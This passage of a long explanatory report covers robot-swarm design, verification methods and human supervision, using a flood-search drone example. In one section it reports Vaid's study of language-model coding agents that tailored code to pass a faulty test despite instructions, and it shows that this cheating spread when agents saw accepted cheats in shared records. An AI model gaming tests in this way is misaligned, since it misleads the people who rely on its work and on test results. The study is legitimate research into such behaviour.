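The number of joint states matters only because the drones affect one another. Forty independent five-way switches have just as many joint states, but an electrician can check them one at a time. Forty drones make only 780 pairs, so testing every pair is feasible, but it would miss behaviour that appears only in larger groups, such as the lopsided splits between riverside and hospital. If the drones are interchangeable and only the number in each behaviour matters, 135,751 combinations remain, which a computer can check easily. This summary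 omits the drones' positions, though, and much of the skill in designing a swarm lies in finding a summary that leaves out nothing important.

### Trial and error, equations and specifications

Most designers work by trial and error, according to *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015). They write a rule, run the swarm, watch what it does and change the rule until they get what they want. This requires no theory and suits almost any task, but it depends on the designer's intuition and gives no assurance about cases the designer didn't try. For example, a spacing rule that works for 40 drones might jam the streets when there are 60.

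Equations for the group average can replace some of the guessing. Suppose the search continues for hours, each searching drone finds someone every 400 seconds on average, and a boat takes 200 seconds on average to relieve a drone that is hovering above a find. Then:

drones that start hovering each second = searching drones ÷ 400

drones that resume searching each second = hovering drones ÷ 200

The numbers settle when the two rates are equal, which happens with about 27 drones searching and 13 hovering. If the boats take 800 seconds, only about 13 drones are searching and 27 are hovering. This simple arithmetic shows the designer that the speed of the boats may matter more than anything in the drones' program.

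Francesca and colleagues describe several uses of such rate equations. Martinoli and colleagues used them to guide the design of robots that collect objects into clusters, and tested the design on up to ten real robots. Later work applied them to robots that cooperate to pull sticks out of the ground, with up to six real robots. The equations work well when robots mix freely and an average describes the group fairly, but they can be misleading when feedback is strong. For example, under the crowd-following rule, the riverside gets 20 drones on average, but a split of 20 and 20 is no more likely than a split of 1 and 39.

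In property-driven design, which Manuele Brambilla and colleagues developed, the designer first states a property the group must have, precisely enough for software to check it. The designer then builds a simple model of the group and revises it until the property holds. After that, the designer writes rules for the individual robots, using the model as a blueprint.

The rescue service might require a 95 per cent probability that at least 25 drones are searching at any given moment. If the drones find people independently of one another and wait an average of 200 seconds for a boat, the model gives a probability of only about 77 per cent. Before writing any of the drones' code, the designer can use the model to find this shortfall and see that cutting the average wait to 140 seconds would raise the probability to about 96 per cent.

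But someone still has to turn the model into individual rules by hand. Francesca and colleagues note that the method requires extensive knowledge of the field. By 2015 its developers had demonstrated it on two tasks, gathering and foraging, with up to 20 robots. It seems most useful for exposing a bad requirement early.

For a few tasks, designers can derive the individual rules from the group goal. Ilachinski describes TERMES, a Harvard system in which robots modelled on termites build towers and pyramids from foam bricks. Each robot can climb a step one brick high, carry a brick, put it down, and keep track of its position relative to a first "seed" brick. Its designers, Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal, wrote software that, given a picture of the finished structure, works out rules that guarantee the robots will build it. TERMES is consistent with Ilachinski's claim that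 no general method exists. The guarantee covers structures that such robots can climb and build, and bricks stay where the robots put them, whereas people in a flood move.

### Letting a computer search for the rules

In automatic design, a computer does the trial and error, as with the evolved controllers that Kolling and colleagues describe. Francesca and colleagues at the Université libre de Bruxelles compared automatic design with design by humans in two experiments involving 350 runs with 20 real robots. The robots were e-pucks, small two-wheeled machines that sense nearby obstacles, light, the shade of the floor and other robots within 70 centimetres.

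| Design method | How it finds a program | What the program consists of |
|---|---|---|
| EvoStick | Simulated evolution | A neural network with 50 adjustable numbers |
| Vanilla | Takes a random sample of programs and discards the weak ones | Up to four behaviours, with conditions for switching |
| Chocolate | Does the same, then repeats the search near the survivors | As for Vanilla |
| Unrestricted human | A person's trial and error | Any code the person likes |
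| Restricted human | A person's trial and error | As for Vanilla |

Vanilla and Chocolate belong to a family of methods called AutoMoDe, which assembles programs from ready-made modules. These experiments used 12 modules. Six were behaviours: exploring, stopping, and moving towards or away from light or other robots. The other six were conditions for switching between behaviours, such as reaching a black patch of floor, having many neighbours, or switching at random with a fixed probability.

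All the robots ran the same program, and the computer scored it by what the group achieved. This avoids what Ilachinski calls the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out how much each robot contributed to the group's success.

Five doctoral students with about two years' experience of swarm robotics each set one task, without knowing which methods the experiment would compare. The tasks included gathering in a shelter with one entrance and forming a connected network over as large an area as possible. Each student then designed programs for two tasks that others had set, using any code they liked for one and only the 12 modules for the other. The students had four hours per task. The automatic methods had 200,000 simulated runs per task, which took about two hours and 20 minutes on 400 processor cores. Everyone designed in simulation only, and the programs went onto the real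 robots unchanged.

*An experiment in automatic design of robot swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) had already reported the initial comparison, which left out Chocolate. The restricted humans did best overall, followed by Vanilla, and both did significantly better than EvoStick and the unrestricted humans. The students had not expected to do better when limited to 12 modules than when designing without restrictions.

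The likely explanation is the reality gap, the difference between a simulator and the world. A flexible program can fit peculiarities of the simulator that don't exist in the real world, while a program made from a few simple modules is less able to. The problem was clearest with EvoStick. One task required robots to cover a white square and surround a black circle. In four of EvoStick's ten runs with real robots, at least one shape had no robot in the right place. However, EvoStick was among the best on the network task.

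In the later comparison, Francesca and colleagues tested Chocolate against Vanilla and the restricted humans, and Chocolate performed best overall. It clearly beat the humans on two of the five tasks, the shelter task and one in which robots had to gather on a black circle. Chocolate and the humans did about equally well on the network task. On a task that involved covering the floor, the typical results of all three methods were within two centimetres of one another.

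This was the first time an automatic method had outperformed human designers of robot swarms in a controlled experiment. However, each method produced only one program per task, so the human result on any task came from one student's afternoon of work. Ten runs show how reliably that program performs, but not how much another student's program would have differed. The students also couldn't test their programs on real robots and correct them, as a professional team would. Still, the result shows that a computer can produce competent individual rules for small, well-defined tasks when people supply good modules and a good way to score performance.

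In Advanced Science News' *Autonomous robot swarms come together to perform a variety of missions*, the roboticist David Garzón Ramos describes newer work that extends automatic design to swarms that must do several tasks in sequence, with each task as a separate criterion in the design search. A swarm used in a flood would need this if it had to search first and then guide boats.

Programs designed for one kind of robot sometimes work on another, but rerunning the design process for the new robot can give better results. Behaviour trees, a more elaborate way of organising a program, often do no better than the simple switching programs that AutoMoDe started with. In one comparison in which the robots could signal to one another, the automatic methods missed the communication strategies that human designers found.

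### How hard the search can get

AutoMoDe's computer has relatively few programs to search because each contains at most four behaviours. The number of possible rules is enormous when units can remember what has happened. For example, a drone that receives one of two signals at each step and chooses one of five behaviours has 25 possible rules if it reacts only to the latest signal. If it remembers every signal, it could face 2,046 different histories over ten steps, which allows 5²⁰⁴⁶ rules, or about 10¹⁴³⁰.

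In 2002 Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved that better software can't remove this difficulty in general. They considered two or more agents that each see part of the situation, act for a limited number of steps and share one score, and asked whether any set of individual rules achieves at least a given average score. This problem is complete for the class NEXP, which means that no algorithm can answer every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

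The proof concerns the hardest cases and assumes that the designer already has a full description of the situation, including all its probabilities. A particular flood search could be much easier. Communication also helps. If the drones could together see everything and share it instantly and freely, a planner could find the best rules in a time that grows as a fixed power of the number of joint states and joint actions. However, 40 drones with five behaviours each would have at least 9 × 10²⁷ joint states.

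Ilachinski relies on a different proof, David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all search algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Ilachinski concludes that no single strategy can suit every situation. This is fair, but the theorem gives equal weight to all problems, including those in which good rules are scattered at random among bad ones. Real tasks tend to be more regular, since spacing drones slightly wider apart usually changes the search only slightly. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a method that works on most of the tasks a rescue service would set.

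### Predicting details and bounding outcomes

Ilachinski also argues that some group behaviours of complex, tightly coupled systems "cannot in principle be predicted" from the local rules without trying every possibility. If he is right, better design methods would reduce the surprises but not eliminate them.

Jochen Fromm proposed a scale of emergent behaviour in 2005. Simple emergence, such as the function of a machine, is predictable. Weak emergence, as in flocks and ant colonies, is predictable in principle. Systems with many competing feedbacks come next and can be chaotic. Strong emergence, at the far end of the scale, is unpredictable even in principle. Most robot swarms seem to show weak emergence, though a designer may not know that a swarm has competing feedbacks until it behaves in unintended ways.

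In 2004, Alan Winfield, Christopher Harper and Julien Nembrini argued for a discipline of "swarm engineering" that would make swarms dependable enough for critical uses. John Harvey has called emergence both the blessing and the curse of swarm systems, which reasonably describes the problem such a discipline would face.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a prediction. A designer who knows the rules and the starting conditions exactly can simulate what the group will do, but there is usually no shortcut that gives the answer without running the simulation. Behaviour that was once surprising can also become predictable with experience. Ilachinski describes the flocking of Reynolds's simulated birds as "entirely unanticipated", but he also reports that film-makers used software with similar rules to generate the battle scenes in *The Lord of the Rings*. By then they knew roughly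 what kind of crowd such rules would produce.

Outside a simulator, nobody knows the starting conditions exactly, and errors can grow. If a difference between two drones' paths doubles every ten seconds, 1 centimetre becomes 50 metres in just over two minutes. By then, no one could predict which street a drone would be in. The rescue service may not need to know, as long as every street is searched and all the drones stay out of the helicopters' way.

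It can therefore be possible to bound a swarm's outcomes without predicting the details of its behaviour. The TERMES robots may place their bricks in a different order each time and still finish the same building. Ilachinski doesn't draw this distinction when he calls swarms unpredictable, but his report does recommend simulation as a way to explore plausible results. It also cites a list by the modeller Joshua Epstein in which one purpose of a model is to "bound outcomes to plausible ranges".

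Under the crowd-following rule, no one can predict whether the riverside will end up with 5 drones or 35. A designer can still calculate that one of the two places will get fewer than 5 drones in 8 cases out of 39 (about 21 per cent), and might decide that this is too often. Limiting each place to 30 drones would guarantee at least 10 at the other. The exact split would still be unpredictable, but that probably wouldn't matter.

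The guarantee holds only if every drone has an up-to-date count. If the drones count arrivals and the flight takes 40 seconds, all 40 drones could be on their way to the riverside before the limit takes effect. A limit that each drone can keep by itself is easier to guarantee. A swarm stays below 60 metres if every drone does, so this requirement splits into 40 identical specifications, which conventional design handles well. The requirement that every street must be searched by at least one drone doesn't split that way once drones leave their strips to hover over people, so the designer has to find out how often late or missing messages would leave a street unsearched.

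## Testing a swarm before it is used

A rescue service needs evidence that its 40 drones will search the town properly before it relies on them in a flood. Engineers get this evidence through verification, which checks that the swarm meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need. A swarm can pass verification but fail validation. If the specification only requires a camera to pass over every street, for example, the drones can meet it and still miss people sheltering under trees.

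### Five stages of testing

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why no single kind of test is enough. Methods that cover very many situations have to simplify them, while the most realistic tests are too slow and expensive to cover many. The Department therefore advises testers to start with single components and cheap tests, then move on to larger systems and more realistic tests. For the flood search, testing could have five stages.

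| Stage | Flood-search test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit checks | One drone finds a dummy on a roof and hovers above it | Whether each drone can do its own job | How drones affect one another |
| Simulation | 40 simulated drones search thousands of simulated towns | Which conditions cause trouble, and roughly how often | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Small physical group | Five real drones search a few streets | Whether the simulator is right about wind, radio and sensors | Problems that need more drones |
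| Full size | 40 real drones search a training village | Crowding in the air and on the radio | Rare failures, or other kinds of town |
| Deliberate faults | Testers stop motors, block messages and falsify positions | How the group copes with those faults | Faults nobody thought of |

Testing a small group of drones can't replace testing a large one. Radio messages, for example, collide more often as drones are added. Suppose that each drone transmits in 5 per cent of time slots, chosen at random, and that two messages in the same slot destroy each other. With five drones, a message gets through if the other four are silent, which happens 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). With 40 drones, a message gets through only 14 per cent of the time (0.95³⁹), even if every radio works perfectly.

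Testers can partly fill the gap by flying a few real drones among simulated ones, as DARPA did in the CODE tests. But a simulated drone creates no airflow to push a real one off course, and it adds traffic to the radio channel only if testers transmit its messages.

Simulation also helps testers decide where to spend their limited flying time, because they learn little from a flight whose result they already know. If simulated searches succeed when 10 per cent of messages are lost and fail at 30 per cent, the most useful flights are probably those that test loss rates in between. The Department says that when realistic tests contradict a large batch of simulations, the usual cause is a flaw in the simulator's models or assumptions. Testers then have to fix the simulator and rerun the batch.

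Testers should start introducing deliberate faults in simulation, even though these faults come last in the table. With five types of fault and 40 drones, there are 200 single faults and 19,500 ways for two drones to have one each, and any of these could start at any moment of the search. A hazard analysis can help testers choose which faults to introduce. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, for example, a team considers what would happen if each control action were missing, harmful, mistimed, or too short or too long. The Department describes a team that did this before flying an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures.

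### Passing alone and failing together

Checks on single units are incomplete because other units create situations that a lone unit never meets. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, showed this with software agents built on language models. Each agent received a programming problem and some tests for its code, but one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

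When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model into teams of 4 and 16 for three rounds. After each round, the agents could read their teammates' code in a shared record, which marked code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record contained only honest work.

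The contrast between 7 and 94 per cent overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. The agents who saw a cheat were also working on problems where a teammate had already cheated, which may have been the easiest ones to cheat on.

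A later experiment allows a fairer comparison because Vaid chose how many accepted cheats each record contained. The share of agents that cheated rose from 44 per cent when the record contained none to 96 per cent when it contained one. With GPT-4.1 the share rose from 9 to 86 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

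Catching the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater per network and no labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent within three rounds. On the second, none of 3,055 agents cheated. A tester who used only the second problem would have concluded that cheating doesn't spread.

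These were all programming tasks, and a drone that follows fixed rules can't pick up a shortcut by reading another drone's code. But it does act on other drones' reports, so a drone that searches perfectly alone will skip a street if a neighbour wrongly marks it as searched. This differs from copying, but in both cases the unit's program stays the same while its inputs change. Vaid's results may apply more directly to drones that run language models and read one another's messages, though the experiments didn't include any.

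Vaid recommends testing agents while they can see other agents' graded work. The equivalent for a drone would be a bench test with messages from 39 imaginary neighbours, some of them wrong. This test would be inexpensive and would catch some problems early, but it would miss feedback between drones because recorded messages don't change in response to what the drone does.

### Units that half work

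A drone that crashes may cause less trouble than one that only partly works. Winfield and Nembrini's *Safety in Numbers* observed that researchers often call swarms robust but less often support the claim with analysis. Bjerknes and Winfield's *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* later tested the claim with ten small wheeled robots called e-pucks.

The robots had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon, although none could sense its direction. Robots with a clear view of the beacon kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shadow of others did, and this difference moved the whole group towards the beacon. The method needed at least five robots to work.

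If a stopped robot had not slowed the others, the swarm would have needed 328 seconds on average to leave it behind. When one robot failed completely, the swarm took 387 seconds. When only its motors failed, the swarm took 879 seconds, because the robot kept signalling and its neighbours stayed close to it. When two robots failed this way, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs.

Bjerknes and Winfield used these results to estimate the reliability of larger swarms. A larger group moves more slowly and must travel further to get clear of a failed robot, so they estimated that recovery takes about 88 seconds for each robot in the swarm. They assumed that a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, and that the group can recover if no more than a tenth of its robots fail during recovery. Ten robots need about 15 minutes to recover and have a 97 per cent chance of success.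 Forty robots need 59 minutes, during which 4.6 of them fail on average, and their chance of success is about 50 per cent.

The figure for 40 robots is extrapolated from trials with ten, on the assumption that every failure is of the worst kind. If half the failures did no harm, the same calculation would give 91 per cent. If the robots ran for 24 hours on average before failing, the largest swarm with a 90 per cent chance of success would grow from about 20 robots to 70.

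Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish teamwork of this kind from parallel work, in which each robot could do the task alone. Most of the flood search is parallel work, but the auction lets a half-working drone hold back the others. A drone that can hover but not move forward still bids, unlike one that has crashed. If the hovering drone is right beside an unsearched gap, it bids almost no extra distance, wins the job and never flies there.

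In response to these findings, Millard (2016) accepted that adding robots doesn't solve the problem and developed a way for robots to detect faults in one another. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), a paper on predicting faults, points out that shutting down or abandoning faulty robots stops them from anchoring the swarm but leaves fewer to do the work. The paper is mainly concerned with missions that need a minimum number of working robots for a long time, but abandoning a drone is probably acceptable in a seven-minute search.

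The flood-search auction could cancel a drone's winning bid if the drone hasn't started moving within 20 seconds. Testers would have to check this rule too, because it could wrongly exclude a healthy drone that is waiting for a helicopter to pass. If each of the 40 drones were healthy and had a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly excluded during a search, there would be a 33 per cent chance of excluding at least one.

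### How many successful runs are enough

If a swarm misses at least one street in a fraction p of its searches, and the test runs are independent, the probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, 300 runs would all succeed only 4.9 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so testers who see no failures in 300 runs can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

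To show with 95% confidence that a swarm's failure rate is below p, testers need n runs without a failure, where (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n = 3/p. Showing that it fails in less than one search in 100 takes about 300 runs, and less than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. At 400 seconds each, 300 runs take 33 hours of flying, while 30,000 take 139 days without a break. A simulator that runs 100 times faster than real time could do the 30,000 in 33 hours, but then the result depends on the simulator being accurate about very rare events.

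A single failure lengthens the test to about 470 runs in total if testers still want to support a failure rate below 1 per cent. If engineers change the software in response, strictly speaking the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different program.

It is also easy to run tests that are not independent. Three hundred runs in the same village on the same calm day are closer to one repeated test than to 300 separate ones. If testers spread the runs evenly over ten kinds of town, they can support the 1 per cent figure for that mixture of towns, but the 30 runs in each kind can only support a failure rate below about 10 per cent for that kind.

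The figure also applies only to the number of drones tested. Three hundred good runs with 40 drones are little evidence about 60.

### Checking every path through a model

Probabilistic model checking avoids sampling error by calculating the probability of an outcome over every possible course of events in a model. For example, a model might have two drones and advance in one-minute steps. In each step, a searching drone has a 10 per cent chance of finding someone and starting to hover, and a hovering drone has a 50 per cent chance of being relieved by a boat. The designer wants to know the probability that, at some point in the first three minutes, neither drone is searching.

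| Searching now | Two searching next | One searching next | None searching next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| One | 45% | 50% | 5% |

The checker works backwards from the last minute. With one minute left, the chance that the search stops is 1 per cent if both drones are searching and 5 per cent if only one is. With two minutes left and both searching, the chance is 1% + (81% × 1%) + (18% × 5%), or 2.7 per cent. The same calculation with one drone searching gives 8 per cent. With three minutes left and both searching, the chance is 1% + (81% × 2.7%) + (18% × 8%), or about 4.6 per cent.

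This result accounts for sequences of events so unlikely that thousands of simulated runs might miss them. But it is exact only for the model. If each searching drone had a 20 per cent chance of finding someone, the answer would be 15.6 per cent, so the designer needs a good estimate of how many people are stranded.

The method becomes impractical as the number of drones grows, because the possible combinations of their states multiply. Recording only how many drones are doing each thing keeps the model small, but *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) notes that this works only if the robots all behave alike. The counts also leave out the drones' positions, which the designer needs to tell whether they have missed a street.

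A model that keeps each robot's position grows very quickly as robots are added. On a grid of 8 by 8 squares, three robots can be arranged in 262,144 ways (64³) and ten in about 10¹⁸. According to *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015), earlier researchers checking one swarm algorithm could not go beyond three robots on a grid of that size. Treating mirror-image arrangements as the same allowed larger checks. How a designer writes the model also affects how large a system the software can analyse. In *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), this limit differed greatly between models that were equivalent in theory.

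### Proofs for any number of drones

Designers can prove some properties of a swarm for any number of drones. Suppose a street is too narrow for two drones to pass. The designers create one digital permit, allow a drone in the street only while it holds the permit, and make it give up the permit before another drone can receive it. No rule creates a second permit, so two drones can never be in the street at once, whether the swarm has 40 drones or 4,000.

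The proof doesn't show that any drone will search the street. If the permit gets lost in transmission, or the drone holding it crashes, no other drone can ever enter. The designers could let a drone keep a copy of the permit until it receives confirmation that the next drone has it, but if the confirmation went missing, there might be two permits and two drones could collide. The designers have to decide whether a collision or an unsearched street is worse.

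For some restricted kinds of swarm, researchers can calculate a cutoff, a size beyond which adding units can't change whether the swarm has the property being checked. If the cutoff were four, checking swarms of up to four drones would show whether every larger swarm has the property. Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio have developed methods for checking groups of any size, including robot swarms. But Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a property holds for all numbers of units. The existing methods also need simplified models, usually with identical units, so they are little help in predicting how a drone with a worn motor will behave in a gust of wind.

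### Safety limits for the whole group

All these methods need a precise statement of what the group must do. Safety standards for robots mostly cover the individual machine, according to Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, who proposed a process for assuring the safety of a swarm's emergent behaviour. They adapted it from guidance on machine learning. It has six stages:

1. Define which safety requirements apply to the swarm.
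2. Turn them into measurable limits on the group's behaviour.
3. Decide what data and test environments the work needs.
4. Design the individual rules and test the behaviour they produce.
5. Verify that behaviour against the limits.
6. Put the program on the real robots and test again.

At each stage, the developers add evidence to a written argument that the swarm is safe. They go back to an earlier stage when they find a problem.

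One example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats at public events. When nothing is faulty, it must have fewer than one collision a day at over half a metre a second. When there are faults, it must have fewer than two. A separate limit for faulty operation is sensible because a large swarm will often contain a faulty robot.

Some of the other limits would be hard to use. One allows such collisions to rise by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the robots lose all communication. Measuring a change that small would take millions of collisions, and a swarm that has fewer than one a day would need thousands of years to produce them. Another limit requires fewer than 10 per cent of the robots to be standing still outside the delivery area at any time, which allows three robots to stop in a swarm of 40 but none in a swarm of five.

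AERoS is a research proposal rather than an official standard, and its first publication didn't include a complete worked example. In a follow-up, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) checked part of the coat example in several ways. Five robots searched a space less than 4 metres square for items to carry and were not allowed into a zone in front of the fire exit. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one and five with physical robots.

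Robots entered the forbidden zone in both simulators and in the physical trials. A robot was in the zone for an average of 46 seconds out of 200 in the detailed simulation and 73 in the physical trials. The gap was wider for the buffer around the zone, which contained more than one robot for 11 seconds in the simulation and 44 in the physical trials. Chance may explain some of the difference because there were so few trials, but a developer who relied on the simulator would have underestimated the problem.

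The researchers also used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which found the same violation. They had built its model from averages of the simulated runs, so the result was not independent confirmation. PRISM did help them notice that the simulated robots spent more time avoiding one another than working, which could stop the swarm from making progress.

Agreement between the methods is less impressive than it sounds, because the robots wandered at random and could not recognise the fire exit, so any reasonable test should have caught them blocking it. A swarm that blocks the exit once in 1,000 runs would be harder to catch. Five physical trials can reveal a common problem, but even if all five had succeeded, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 45 per cent.

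### What official guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook advises testers of military systems and excludes commercial systems not intended for military use, but a rescue service could still borrow its methods. Its companion, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), includes emergent behaviour among the things to test during development, when changes are cheaper. Since December 2024, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has set policy, responsibilities and procedures for the later operational tests. Operational tests are separate from the legal review of a new weapon.

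In the guidebook, the Department of Defense advises testers to combine simulations, proofs and test flights into one argument for the system's safety. It warns that testing parts together is necessary but not enough to detect every emergent behaviour. It also expects testing to continue after delivery, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. The Department doesn't claim its methods guarantee success.

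One of its recommendations is runtime assurance, in which a separate, simpler program monitors the system during a mission and takes over if it is about to do something unsafe. The Department accepts weaker evidence about the main software if testers have validated this monitor. That seems reasonable for a limit each drone can check by itself, such as a maximum height. It helps less when the swarm misses a street, because there may be no single drone able to notice the gap.

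Monitors can also interact. Suppose each drone's monitor makes it land when it loses satellite positioning. That may be sensible for one drone, but if a tall building blocks the signal for a squad of ten, all ten will land in the floodwater at once. Testers therefore need to trigger many monitors together. Other operators' machines may also be in the area, and the US think tank CNAS (2025) treats interactions between AI systems as a test problem in addition to the difficulties of each system alone.

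### Whether a swarm can be verified

There is a strong case that swarms can't be verified. Test flights cover a tiny fraction of the situations a swarm could meet, and proofs apply only to a model of the swarm. Ilachinski argues that testers can't always work out the group's behaviour from the rules its members follow. The number of possible faults grows with the size of the swarm, and a software update can invalidate earlier results.

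This argument is a good one against claiming that a swarm is safe in general, but it also applies to most complicated machines. Nobody tests an airliner in every possible situation. Engineers approve machines for stated uses within stated limits. Swarms are harder to approve this way because many of their requirements apply only to the group, and test results for a swarm of one size may not hold for another. Even so, testers can support some useful claims about the flood search.

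| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| No drone flies above 60 metres | Unit tests and a monitor on every drone | A faulty height sensor |
| There are never two drones in the narrow street | A proof for any number of drones | Software that copies the permit |
| 40 drones search every street in at least 99 per cent of floods like those tested | 300 independent runs without a failure | More drones, worse radio or new software |
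| The swarm never leaves anyone behind | None of these methods could supply it | One person hidden under a tree |

The case for bounded claims is more convincing, but the third claim depends heavily on the words "like those tested". The drones can measure some of the relevant conditions. If testers never went beyond 10 per cent message loss and the drones are losing 30 per cent of their messages, the software can warn the operator that the claim no longer applies. Other differences are harder to detect. A town full of glass greenhouses might confuse the cameras without changing anything the drones measure, and the software would give no warning if testers had never thought of greenhouses.

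## Supervising a swarm while it operates

Suppose two minutes into the flood search, the map shows a street by the river that no drone has searched. Before sending one there, the operator has to judge whether the map is right, how the order would affect the rest of the search, whether a drone would get there anyway, and whether to give the order now or in half a minute. The operator needs to know what the swarm is doing at that moment, and tests before the flood show only how it usually performs.

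### How many drones one person can handle

Researchers estimate how many robots one person can handle with a figure called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions. If a drone has a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds, the fan-out, or number of drones one operator can manage, is 13. After instructing one drone, the operator has time to instruct 12 others before the first needs attention again. Attending to all 40 would take 400 seconds, leaving each drone alone for 390 seconds, more than three times its neglect time. Taranta and colleagues cite earlier research that similarly found one person could command between eight and 12 robots at once.

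Even 13 is optimistic, because it requires the operator to be busy every second and the drones to need help at regular intervals. If three get stuck at the same time, two have to wait.

The operator could instead address five groups of eight drones. If a group can also manage alone for 120 seconds and takes 10 seconds to instruct, the limit becomes 13 groups, or 104 drones, and the five groups need only 50 seconds of attention in every 130. But a group may need help sooner than a single drone does. If each of its eight drones has a problem every 120 seconds on average, the group has one every 15 seconds, and the limit falls to 2.5 groups, or 20 drones. For the operator to handle all five groups, each has to last 40 seconds between requests for help, so the drones must solve five out of every eight problems themselves.

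Kolling and colleagues compare tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. Drawing a search area on a map takes the same effort for 40 drones as for 400, provided the drones can avoid one another. When the operator directs independent robots one by one, effort grows in proportion to their number. It grows faster when the operator also has to coordinate the robots, as when several push the same box.

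An operator who addresses drones in groups loses track of individual drones. If the screen shows only each group's average position, a drone in a group of eight that drifts 400 metres off course moves the group's mark by 50 metres, the width of one camera strip. An outline around the group would stretch, but the operator couldn't tell from it whether the drone had drifted away or stopped above a family. Neither the mark nor the outline would reveal a broken camera on a drone that stayed on course.

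### Seeing what the swarm is doing

For some purposes, an operator doesn't need to see every robot. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, asked people to predict what a swarm would do next. People who saw only the swarm's average position and an ellipse around it predicted as accurately as people who saw every robot. People who saw only a few leaders predicted less accurately. Kolling and colleagues describe a foraging experiment in which operators also did about as well with the swarm's average position and direction as with the position of every robot.

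A search swarm spreads out, though, so an ellipse around the 40 drones would cover most of the town whether they were searching it well or badly. The operator would probably learn more from a map showing where the drones have searched and how old each report is. Clark, Naiseh and colleagues, in *Industry Led Use-Case Development for Human-Swarm Operations*, asked 11 professionals who design or operate uncrewed vehicles to work out how people would use swarms. The resulting plan for a search after a hurricane includes a "fog of war" on the map and splits supervision between an operator, who looks after the drones, and an analyst, who checks what they have found and decides where to send rescuers.

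*Limited Bandwidth Recognition of Collective Behaviors in Bio-Inspired Swarms* (Brown and Goodrich, 2014) examines how to identify a swarm's pattern of movement without observing every robot. Software can do some of the identification. In research that Kolling and colleagues cite, small samples of robots' turning rates and numbers of neighbours were enough to distinguish a flock from a ring.

Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, tested whether people could recognise gathering, flocking and spreading against background noise. Participants recognised all three well. Gathering was the easiest, and how long they watched affected how well they recognised flocking. A rescue operator must also judge whether the swarm is doing the right thing, since it could be flocking away from the river instead of towards it. A swarm that is going wrong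 may also behave in a way that resembles none of the three patterns.

In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) measured operators' situation awareness, which covers perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. Perception and prediction were key to performance. What operators actually knew about the swarm affected both their performance and how well informed they felt. They also performed better with repeated attempts, so a rescue service shouldn't judge an interface by an operator's first try.

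The number of drones in a swarm may change during a mission as some fail or join. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed people seven-second clips of flocking drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by 2 between clips. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones that changed by 4 to 16.

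After a small decrease, people generally found the task as hard as, or harder than, when the swarm had been the same size all along. After a small increase, they generally found it as easy or easier. Small changes in either direction made little difference to accuracy. When the swarm changed by eight drones, the pattern in workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. Hunt and colleagues think a large change resets the operator's mental state, and suggest that designers could use such changes deliberately to relieve operators after a busy period.

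That advice goes further than the results. Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger jumps would push workload further from its usual level, but the differences shrank, and they proposed the reset afterwards to explain this. They also acknowledge that software could often report a missing drone on its own. A rescue service would need much better evidence before it tried to help the operator by withdrawing eight drones from a search. The safer conclusion is that an operator may still feel the strain for a while after the swarm gets smaller.

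### Waiting before the next order

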